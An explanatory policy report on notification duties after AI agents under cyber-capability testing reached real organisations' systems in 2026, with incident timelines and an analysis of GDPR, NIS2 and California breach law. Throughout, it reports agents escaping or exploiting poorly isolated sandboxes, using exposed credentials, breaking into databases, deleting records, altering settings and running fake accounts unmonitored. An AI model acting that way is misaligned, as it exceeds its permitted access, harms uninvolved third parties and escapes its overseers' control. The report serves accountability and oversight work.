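# What AI developers owe outside organisations whose systems their agents affect during testing

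## The parties and the four kinds of notice

AI developers test whether their models can break into computers, mostly before release and on simulated networks. In 2026 several of these tests reached the live systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each described at least one such case. Afterwards the testers often had information that the affected organisation would have wanted immediately. Nobody has settled who must pass that information on, to whom, how soon and in how much detail. The rules on reporting computer intrusions were developed for criminals and their victims, and a company testing its own product fits neither role well.

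The law firm Lewis Silkin distinguishes incidents in which a person uses AI to attack more effectively from incidents in which the agent is the cause. The question of what developers owe outsiders after a test arises in the second kind, where there is no human attacker to blame or catch.

### Agents, tests and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something, for example by opening a file, sending an email or running a command on another machine. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes an agent as running in a loop. A control program, called the harness, gives the model its task and the history of tool calls and their results. The model either outputs the next call or ends the task. If it outputs a call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop.

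The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents plan and pursue goals in this way with much less human oversight than earlier systems had. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incident with an ordinary AI system may come down to a single input and output, while an agent's incident unfolds over a long sequence of steps. Usually nobody approves those steps individually. But the loop needs a history to run, so running it also produces a detailed record of what the agent did, which lasts as long as somebody stores it.

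In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company network. It hires an outside evaluator, who builds a fictional company on a handful of virtual machines, hides a short string of text on one of them and instructs the agent to retrieve it. By mistake, one machine has a working internet connection. In the middle of a Saturday night, when nobody is watching, the agent fails to get into the fictional company, searches more widely and finds a database that belongs to a real firm of eleven people selling bicycle parts. The agent logs in with the database's default password, reads a few hundred customer records and copies a second password that someone had stored in one of the tables. It finds no hidden string and moves on.

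The evaluator in this story is running a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than how it behaves for ordinary customers. The hunt for a hidden string is a standard format called capture the flag, which human security specialists also train on. Evaluators often run it on a simulated network called a cyber range.

Developers switch off safeguards for such tests so that they can measure the model's own abilities. A commercial model normally runs behind classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If an attack fails with the filters on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as "to measure what the underlying model can do", and the company uses the results to design the safeguards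 that will ship with the model.

Testers differ in how many safeguards they switch off. Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but left the model's own safety training in place. In its July statement on the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) described models with reduced refusals and no production classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests with some filters disabled and open internet access, on the reasoning that a capable human attacker would have that access too.

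When a developer tests a model without safeguards, protecting outsiders depends entirely on containment, though such testing is not careless in itself. Anthropic judges that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and that testing without them is safe only with proper containment.

Containment usually means a sandbox. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the sandbox in the Hugging Face case as an isolated computing environment without internet access. In practice, sandboxes vary in how isolated they are. OpenAI's let the models install software packages through an internal relay, and the models escaped through a flaw in that relay.

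A sandbox can also isolate agents from some systems and not others. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other machines but deliberately left them access to the internet. AISI could therefore accurately report that no agent had escaped the sandbox, even though agents had acted against real people and organisations. This kind of sandbox protects the tester but would not protect the bicycle firm.

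Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures: OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. The differences matter for deciding who was at fault, but they all look the same to the bicycle firm, because in each case an outsider has got into its database.

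### Who is involved

The developer trains the model and runs or commissions the test. The evaluator carries out the test. It may be the developer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case, or a private firm such as Irregular, which tests models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A government institute that tests models, such as AISI, also counts as an evaluator.

The affected organisation is the outside body whose systems, accounts or data the agent reached without permission. The bicycle firm has no contract with the developer or the evaluator and may never have heard of either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found this to be a general weakness in how people build agents. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 items in its corpus, but this rarely led to any notice or way to challenge what the agent did. The person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave the agent permission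 to act.

The two sides are often connected by an intermediary, meaning a platform, host or package registry through which the agent acted. In the example, this is the cloud company that rents the firm its database server. The evaluator may have only an IP address, which the cloud company can match to a customer's name and telephone number. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where programmers share code, to notify the users the agents had dealt with.

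One organisation can have more than one role. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, also hosts other people's models and data. A platform can likewise be both an intermediary for its users and an affected organisation, for instance when an agent opens false accounts on it.

The last party is the public authority, a regulator or other official body that receives reports, such as the European AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. It has no part in the test and no particular reason to know about it unless somebody tells it.

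### What each recipient can do

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts messages after a computer incident into coordination among those handling it, formal notification, communication with the public, and the sharing of threat information with others. Its "notification" category covers affected customers, partners and regulators together. This report separates them, which gives four kinds of notice, because after an agent's break-in the bicycle firm and a regulator would do different things with the same facts.

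**Direct notice** goes to the affected organisation and is the only kind that lets someone fix the vulnerability. Nelson and colleagues list the usual repairs, among them installing patches, changing passwords and restoring systems from clean backups. How much the firm can do depends on what the message contains. If the developer writes only "One of our agents accessed your database", the firm would replace the default password but not the second password, the one in the table, which may give access to something more valuable. The firm also needs to know that anyone could have got in the same way, so that it can check whether someone more harmful did so earlier. It may also owe its own customers an explanation.

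An **authority report** goes to a regulator or other public body, which can oversee the developer but cannot itself take steps such as changing the bicycle firm's password. Arnold and Llerena argue for such reports because AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. They suggest that an official might ask how long the developer took to detect the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly it alerted the affected parties. An authority that receives several reports can also see patterns that no single firm could, and warn other companies with the same weakness.

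With **peer sharing**, the developer or evaluator tells others in the same business, usually in confidence, so that they can check their own tests. In the example, the cause was a wrongly configured machine at the evaluator, so any other developer that used the same set-up has reason to recheck its transcripts. The example is realistic. In an August statement on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents from the same testing environment that involved other laboratories. Peers need details of the technical cause but have little need for the bicycle firm's name.

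**Public disclosure** is an account that anyone can read. It lets outsiders judge the developer's conduct and its version of events, and request more detail. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure for a fuller one. Publication can also serve as peer sharing. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs because OpenAI had published, and found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about.

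A developer can give any one of the four kinds of notice without giving the others. It could telephone the bicycle firm, apologise, help it change its passwords and tell nobody else, which the firm might well prefer. It could file a confidential report with a regulator without telling the firm, leaving the default password in place for another year. It could describe the faulty machine to a closed meeting of laboratories with every identifying detail removed. Or it could publish a candid article about "a small online retailer", which the firm's owner might read without recognising the firm. Anthropic published its account while it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations concerned. A developer may also give notice that the law does not require. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI, which did publish, may have had no duty under the American state laws to report the Hugging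 Face incident to anyone.

An evaluator's report to the developer falls outside the four kinds of notice because it does not inform the affected organisation. If the developer and the evaluator each assume that the other will contact that organisation, neither will do so.

### Who holds the record

Suppose the bicycle firm keeps logs. The only relevant line shows a login with the correct password at 2.14 in the morning, from an address at a cloud company. The evaluator's transcript contains every query the agent sent, every row returned, the second password, and the model's written reasoning about its next step.

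Most notification law nevertheless places the duty on the bicycle firm. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face case, explains that duties under British and EU data-protection law depend on the security failure and its consequences for personal data, not on the nature of the attacker, and that the victim "remains the regulated party". But a firm that never notices an intrusion has nothing to report, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. HSF Kramer singles out the EU AI Act as different because it puts a reporting duty on the model's provider, but the provider reports to public authorities, not to the bicycle firm.

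The rules take this form because of the situation their drafters had in mind. Security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes a malicious actor and a system operator who suffers the harm. NIST's guide, for example, advises organisations to prepare for a call from a stranger who claims that one of their machines is attacking the stranger's systems. In that case, the victim has noticed the attack and calls the source. After an agent breaks into a system during testing, the developer often has to call the victim instead. The guide does recommend notifying affected third parties, in line with legal and contractual requirements, but the bicycle firm has no contract with anybody in the test.

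*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the American law firm Lowenstein, argues that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event prompted it to. Hugging Face caught its intruder without help, so the alert goes too far when it adds that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. However, Hugging Face could not work out whose agent it was. Cameron concludes in *The five-day gap* that a victim may have to decide whom to notify, and what to tell them, while another lab holds the facts the victim needs.

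The developer's record is often the fullest, but it is rarely complete. Thompson Coburn (2026), another law firm, notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face had to combine their information before either understood the whole event. The developer and the bicycle firm would have to do the same. The transcript shows that the agent copied a second password, but not that the password also opens the payroll or that a thief had used the same default login in January. Only the firm can find that out, and it will not start looking until someone tells it about the incident.

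Proposals for filling the gap mostly borrow from three existing practices:

- Breach notification is the legal duty of an organisation that holds data to tell a regulator, and often the people concerned, when a security failure has exposed that data.
- Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker privately about a flaw and publishing after a fix or a deadline, and it is settled enough that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, contrasted its rules on whom to tell and when with the improvised habits of AI research.
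- Incident reporting sends accounts of harmful events, and under some schemes of near misses, to a body that collects them, so that, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain, people can trace causes, hold someone to account and make a repeat less likely.

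## The 2026 testing incidents and when each affected organisation was told

Four dates matter in each incident: when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, when the tester told the affected organisation, and when the public found out. The third is the hardest to establish. Several testers have said they contacted the affected organisations but have not said when, and most of those organisations remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them.

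### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts of it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026 and released a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report with a chronology timed to the minute.

OpenAI's chronology starts well before the break-in, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking, and found that the agents were using the internal package relay to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the relay down. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level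 control of the relay. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the public internet again.

OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. They could have led OpenAI to keep the test switched off, but not to notify Hugging Face of the July break-in, which had not happened yet.

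On 26 May, agents in unrelated research found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's platform. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents getting internet access they should not have had. It is unclear whether that team knew what the agents had done on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this episode to the July break-in, and its chronology has no entry for telling Hugging Face or the users about it. If anyone at OpenAI knew what had happened, the company had a reason to contact Hugging Face nearly eight weeks before it reported the July break-in.

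The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught it with its own monitoring, closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing its passwords and keys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. At the time, it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model anyone can download.

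On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its own data. The two companies were therefore in contact three days before either understood the connection.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The exchange that OpenAI had started to warn about leaked credentials therefore also served as notice that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the next day.

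Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the intrusion began and one day after the alert that led OpenAI to discover the connection. By then Hugging Face had done most of the urgent repairs. The notice mainly gave it the intruder's identity and access to OpenAI's half of the evidence.

### The other accounts that OpenAI's agents used

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The agents used one of the four to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so it had presumably notified some by then, but it gave no dates. It also did not say whether anyone had told the account holders, who are not necessarily the service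 owners.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that one of the services became public on 28 July, when Reuters reported that the agents had also reached Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Hugging Face then amended its account to clarify that the agents had entered a program run by one of Modal's customers and that Modal's infrastructure was intact. OpenAI's technical report dates the first entry into that program to 9 July, the same day the attack begins in Forlini's timeline. The date the customer learned of the entry is not public.

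### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic had no announcement from a victim to work from. Prompted by OpenAI's statement, it began its search on Thursday 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the end of Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it sent notices to the three affected organisations and to Irregular, the evaluator whose test environments were involved. It published its findings on 30 July.

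Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, and four of those six hit the same organisation. The earliest dated from April, so about three months or more passed before that organisation could have been told. Once Anthropic knew, it took three days, including a weekend, to give notice.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic partly explained its own failure to notice in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

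The count of three organisations may leave out some of those affected. In one incident, Claude published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counted as affected because Claude later entered its infrastructure. Anthropic also notified the registry that hosted the package. Anthropic did not say in July whether anyone had contacted the owners of the other 14 systems.

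A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to review the incidents, when it found a batch that its first search had missed. One transcript recorded a break-in from January 2026, also during a test that SecurityWeek traces to Irregular. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the model repeatedly tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but an error in the test software prevented it from stopping. The model went on to break into a real organisation's machine, read one person's personal information and change the system's settings to make access easier.

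The delay matters because, if nobody reversed the change in the meantime, the organisation's machine was more open than its owner intended for at least six months. Anthropic made the case public on 9 September and said in the same post that it had notified all affected parties, which should include the organisation it had been unable to reach in July. It did not say when it had notified either organisation.

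### The AI Security Institute

The British institute, AISI, detected its incident faster than Anthropic detected its own, because AISI's security monitoring caught the activity while the test was still running. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July the monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

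Some of the people the agents contacted had become suspicious before anyone notified them. The volunteer who maintained an open-source project refused a malicious contribution from one of the agents, and a member of the public opened a suspect file only inside an isolated environment. Neither knew that the messages came from fake accounts run by an agent in a government test.

AISI published on 4 August. It says it told GitHub before publishing, but it doesn't give the date of that message or of its messages to GitHub's users and other affected parties. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days after detection. No public account gives the date when AISI told Anthropic, whose model had done most of the work likely to cause damage.

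AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted. But a project maintainer who had spent time arguing with fictitious contributors had an interest in knowing they were fictitious, and may not have been told for up to a week.

### One evaluator, four developers

The Anthropic incidents were part of a larger set. Irregular had built similar tests for several developers, and in each case a test that was supposed to be sealed off had a live internet connection. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had done much the same thing as Anthropic's.

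OpenAI reported this second incident on 4 August, in the same statement as the AISI one. Its model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified", but did not say in the statement who notified them or when, or give the date of the break-in.

On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment. Irregular called it the same issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. In the statements Reuters carried, neither Meta nor Irregular said whether anyone had told the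 affected company.

Google was the last developer to confirm an incident publicly. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as saying that her team had contacted the affected entities, but again there is no date for that contact. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Google had known for about seven weeks when it spoke publicly. It may have told the three companies at any point from July to September.

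Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the four announcements described substantially one problem at one supplier. That is fair about the cause but not the timing. Constantin places the incidents in May, which matches Google's account, but Anthropic dates its own incidents to January and April onwards.

The number of affected organisations is also uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target that shared its name with a real company or website. If they were running the same exercise, several of their models may have attacked the same company, but none of the developers has said whether that happened. The total could therefore be smaller than the sum of the announcements, and several developers may have had to notify the same company.

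### Cases from September to November

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had been using DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 17,000, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The case became public only because outsiders pieced it together from the site's edit history, though posting on a wiki that anyone can edit is less serious than breaking into a database.

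OpenAI then disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from October 2025. Most concerned behaviour inside its own systems, but a few involved outsiders. In one, a model searched GitHub for access keys that other people had exposed. OpenAI also announced a timetable for disclosing incidents publicly, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company will report straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer, and the article gives no fixed limit for them. The timetable therefore appears loosest for the incidents in which outsiders have most at stake, and it does not cover when OpenAI will notify them directly.

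The next cases were in India, where the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI models under test had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read personal data and confidential business records. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and The Hindu, quotes the agency as saying it received "multiple voluntary disclosures from AI model providers". A Press Trust of India story in Deccan Chronicle, *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), adds that none of the organisations had detected the access, and that each case emerged only when the developer disclosed it after an internal review. The Hindu also gives some credit to the agency's own search for such activity.

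CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says*, 2026). The incidents may be new, or some may be the Indian part of incidents that developers had already announced elsewhere. Either way, the developers had reported to an authority. It is not established when the organisations themselves heard, or from whom.

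The most recent case involved a security researcher rather than a large developer testing its own agent. WorkOS, which makes software tools for developers, found on 30 October that somebody was pulling customer records in bulk out of an internal sales tool. It traced the first unauthorised access to 25 October and disclosed the breach on 2 November, before it knew who was responsible. By 6 November the researcher had come forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the researcher had been running hacking benchmarks with an AI tool called ARTEX when the agent left its sandbox.

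WorkOS and Hugging Face are the clearest examples of companies that caught an agent themselves. Each detected an intrusion and announced it despite being unable to identify the source, which the public learned only later. Hugging Face made its announcement before the tester realised its own involvement. On the available evidence, most of the other organisations never noticed an intrusion.

### What the companies' own accounts cannot show

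Almost all of these dates come from the organisations that caused the incidents, and some of their first accounts proved unreliable. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which gave it more credit than its later chronology supports. According to that chronology, the internal discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion there, and concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

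Anthropic also revised its July account. In describing the most serious incident, it had said that Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September post added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company needs to know about deletions to restore what it lost. It is not public whether Anthropic had already told the affected company privately in July or learned of the deletions only later. Anthropic also withdrew its explanation that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and said it had made that claim partly because it wanted to publish quickly. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the correction also means that a prompt notice may be wrong in ways that matter to the recipient.

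A search cannot establish that nothing else happened. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Its second covered roughly 481 million transcripts, which an automated filter cut to 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", so there could have been milder ones. The August review of Anthropic's internal tests also found that models had made use of badly configured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system.

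The known incidents are only those that somebody chose to publish or that outsiders found, so nobody can calculate from them how often such tests go wrong. A company that searches for incidents and doesn't report what it finds leaves no public record. Google and Irregular knew about Google's incidents for weeks before a newspaper reported them. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, citing a staff member who had told Time magazine about related incidents inside the company. OpenAI disclosed its six incidents a week later.

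Outside reviews may fill some of the gaps. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. But an assessment of a model's behaviour might not examine whether or when a small company received a message it could use. Very little of the direct evidence for that, which would be the messages and the recipients' recollections, is public.

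### The dates side by side

All dates are in 2026. "Unknown" marks a date that the public accounts described above do not establish.

| Tester and affected organisation | Agent activity | Detection | Direct notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
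| OpenAI: four accounts on other services | From 9 July | OpenAI, during its July review | Under way by 28 July; exact dates unknown | 28 July |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Sent 27 July; two reached by 30 July, the other by 9 September | 30 July |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests: one further case | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September; exact date unknown | 9 September |
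| AISI: GitHub users and others | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub before publication; exact dates unknown for all | 4 August |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests: one website | Unknown | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August; exact date and sender unknown | 4 August |
| Meta, in Irregular's tests: one company | Unknown | Irregular told Meta in late July | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google, in Irregular's tests: three companies | May | Irregular told Google in late July | By 18 September; exact date unknown | 18 September |
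| OpenAI: DSEwiki | Unknown | Outside researchers reported it on 4 September; OpenAI's own date unknown | Unknown | Researchers, 4 September; OpenAI, 5 September |
| OpenAI: owners of keys exposed on GitHub | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
| Several unnamed developers: Indian organisations | Unknown | Developers' internal reviews; dates unknown | Unknown | CERT-In, 15 October |
| Independent researcher: WorkOS | 25–30 October | WorkOS, 30 October | By 6 November; exact date unknown | 2 November; cause given 6 November |

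## The case for a breach-style duty to tell the affected organisation

Data-breach law is a natural model for a duty to tell the affected organisation, because it already makes companies report intrusions they might prefer to keep quiet. But the law puts the duty on the organisation that held the data.

### What breach law requires, and of whom

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places duties on two kinds of organisation. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company or cloud host does. The bicycle firm is the controller of its customers' records.

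A "personal data breach" triggers the duties. Article 4(12) defines this as a security failure that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, disclosed or accessed, whether by accident or unlawfully. Access alone is enough, so the agent would have caused a breach by reading a few hundred customer records, even if it had copied none of them.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify its data-protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If it reports late, it must explain why. The report must describe what happened, the likely consequences and the steps the controller has taken, give the approximate number of people and records involved where possible, and name a contact. The controller can provide details it doesn't have yet in stages. It must also keep a record of every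 breach, including those it didn't have to report.

A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay", though there is no fixed deadline in hours. It does not first have to work out how serious the breach is, because the controller is responsible for that judgement.

Finally, *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* requires the controller to tell the people whose data was breached, in plain language, when the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. There are exceptions, such as when encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder.

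The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours. It also proposed requiring a report only for breaches likely to create a high risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The EU's two data-protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that final negotiations were still to come, so the 72-hour rule still applied.

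A second European law, the NIS2 directive, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. It applies to significant incidents whether or not they involve personal data. According to HSF Kramer, the affected organisation must send a national authority or that authority's computer-emergency team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month. The early warning must also indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered during a test would struggle to answer that question, which the developer could answer easily.

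American states have their own breach laws, the first of which was California's, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code. A business that owns or licenses computerised personal information must tell the Californians concerned if an unauthorised person has acquired it, or probably has. Since January 2026 it has generally had 30 days from discovery to do so. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice. A firm that only holds data for another business must tell the owner immediately after discovering the breach.

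California's law covers less than the GDPR. It applies only when data is acquired, not just accessed, and only to certain unencrypted data, such as a name together with a social security number, or an email address together with its password. If the agent had taken only names and delivery addresses from a Californian bicycle firm, the firm would not have to notify its customers under this section.

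A pending federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will also require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed its statutory deadline for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

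All these laws bind the organisation that held the data or ran the system, or a contractor working for it. None of them mentions whoever broke in, because intruders are usually criminals who would not report themselves. This makes the duties lopsided when the intruder is a well-known company with a legal department. A European bicycle firm that fails to report a breach it knows about risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer can keep quiet about the same break-in without violating any of these rules, unless it counts as a holder of the data itself.

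### Whether copying the data makes the developer a holder

The agent's access to a bicycle shop's customer records might count as a data breach. The evaluator's transcript contains the rows the agent read, so the evaluator, and probably the developer, now stores those customers' names and addresses.

Under the GDPR, storing personal data is a form of processing, and whoever decides the purpose and means of processing is a controller. Once the developer's staff find these records, someone has to choose whether to keep them for the investigation, show them to an outside reviewer or delete them. From then on the developer looks much like a controller, even though nobody there decided to collect the records.

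Article 33 would not help the bicycle firm much. It would have the developer report to a regulator, and only about a breach of data the developer was responsible for. The firm was responsible for the data when the break-in happened. A second leak, from the developer's copy, would fit the rule better. In one of the incidents Anthropic described in July, Claude sent a security company's credentials to an outside collection point it had set up. If an agent did that with customer records and a stranger found them there, the developer might well have to report a breach of its own.

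Article 14 of the GDPR is a less obvious possibility. It requires a controller that obtained someone's personal data from another source to tell that person, normally within a month, what data it holds and where the data came from. A developer would surely invoke the exception for disproportionate effort. If the exception didn't apply, the bicycle firm's customers could hear about the break-in from an AI company before the firm itself found out.

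The GDPR's territorial scope is another obstacle. The regulation covers a company with no establishment in the EU only when its processing relates to offering goods or services to people there, or to monitoring their behaviour. The large American developers sell to Europeans, but a hacking test is not obviously related to those sales.

California's rule for firms that hold other people's data seems a closer fit, but applying it here would take a strained and untested reading. The rule requires a business that maintains data it doesn't own to tell the owner immediately after a breach, and a developer with the customer records in its logs literally maintains such data. But the statute defines a breach as an unauthorised acquisition of information that the business maintains, and at the time of the break-in the bicycle firm was maintaining it. A court would therefore have to treat the developer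 as both the custodian of the data and the intruder who took it.

Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, a commentary from the law firm Foley Hoag, writes that it "is not yet clear" whether a company whose AI system causes a breach at someone else's facility is responsible for notification. Even on the most generous reading, any duty would depend on what the database contained. If an agent took the second password but no customer records, the developer would have no personal data to be responsible for, although the affected firm would arguably be in more danger.

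### The argument for extending the duty

Among the law firms that have written about these incidents, Lowenstein Sandler comes closest to recommending a duty. It advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's environment and reach theirs. Thompson Coburn, in *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026), expects contractual notification duties and data-breach laws to be among the main sources of legal exposure for now. A large company that buys from a developer can realistically rely on a contract, but the bicycle firm cannot. The full version of the proposal, a statute requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their agents have entered, is best understood as an argument by analogy with breach law.

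The closest analogy is a data processor's duty to tell the controller about a breach. Lawmakers imposed that duty, which does not depend on fault, because a processor may find out first and the controller cannot protect anyone until it knows. A developer holding the transcript of a break-in likewise has information that the affected organisation needs, and it has less excuse than a processor for keeping quiet, since its own agent broke in.

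The analogy is imperfect because a processor knows its client's name and telephone number, while a developer may have only an IP address. The duty could allow time to find the owner, so this difficulty is a poor reason to reject it.

The most important argument is that organisations often do not notice an agent, as in the Anthropic and Indian cases, so neither the regulator nor the customers hear about it. The GDPR requires firms to have measures for detecting breaches, but many eleven-person firms would not find a login with the correct password suspicious.

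Stolen passwords make the delay dangerous. The firm can't undo an agent's reading of a customer record, but it can change a stolen password in a few minutes. Until it does, anyone who has the password can use it. The bicycle firm's second password is now in the transcript as well as in the firm's own table, so more people could find it.

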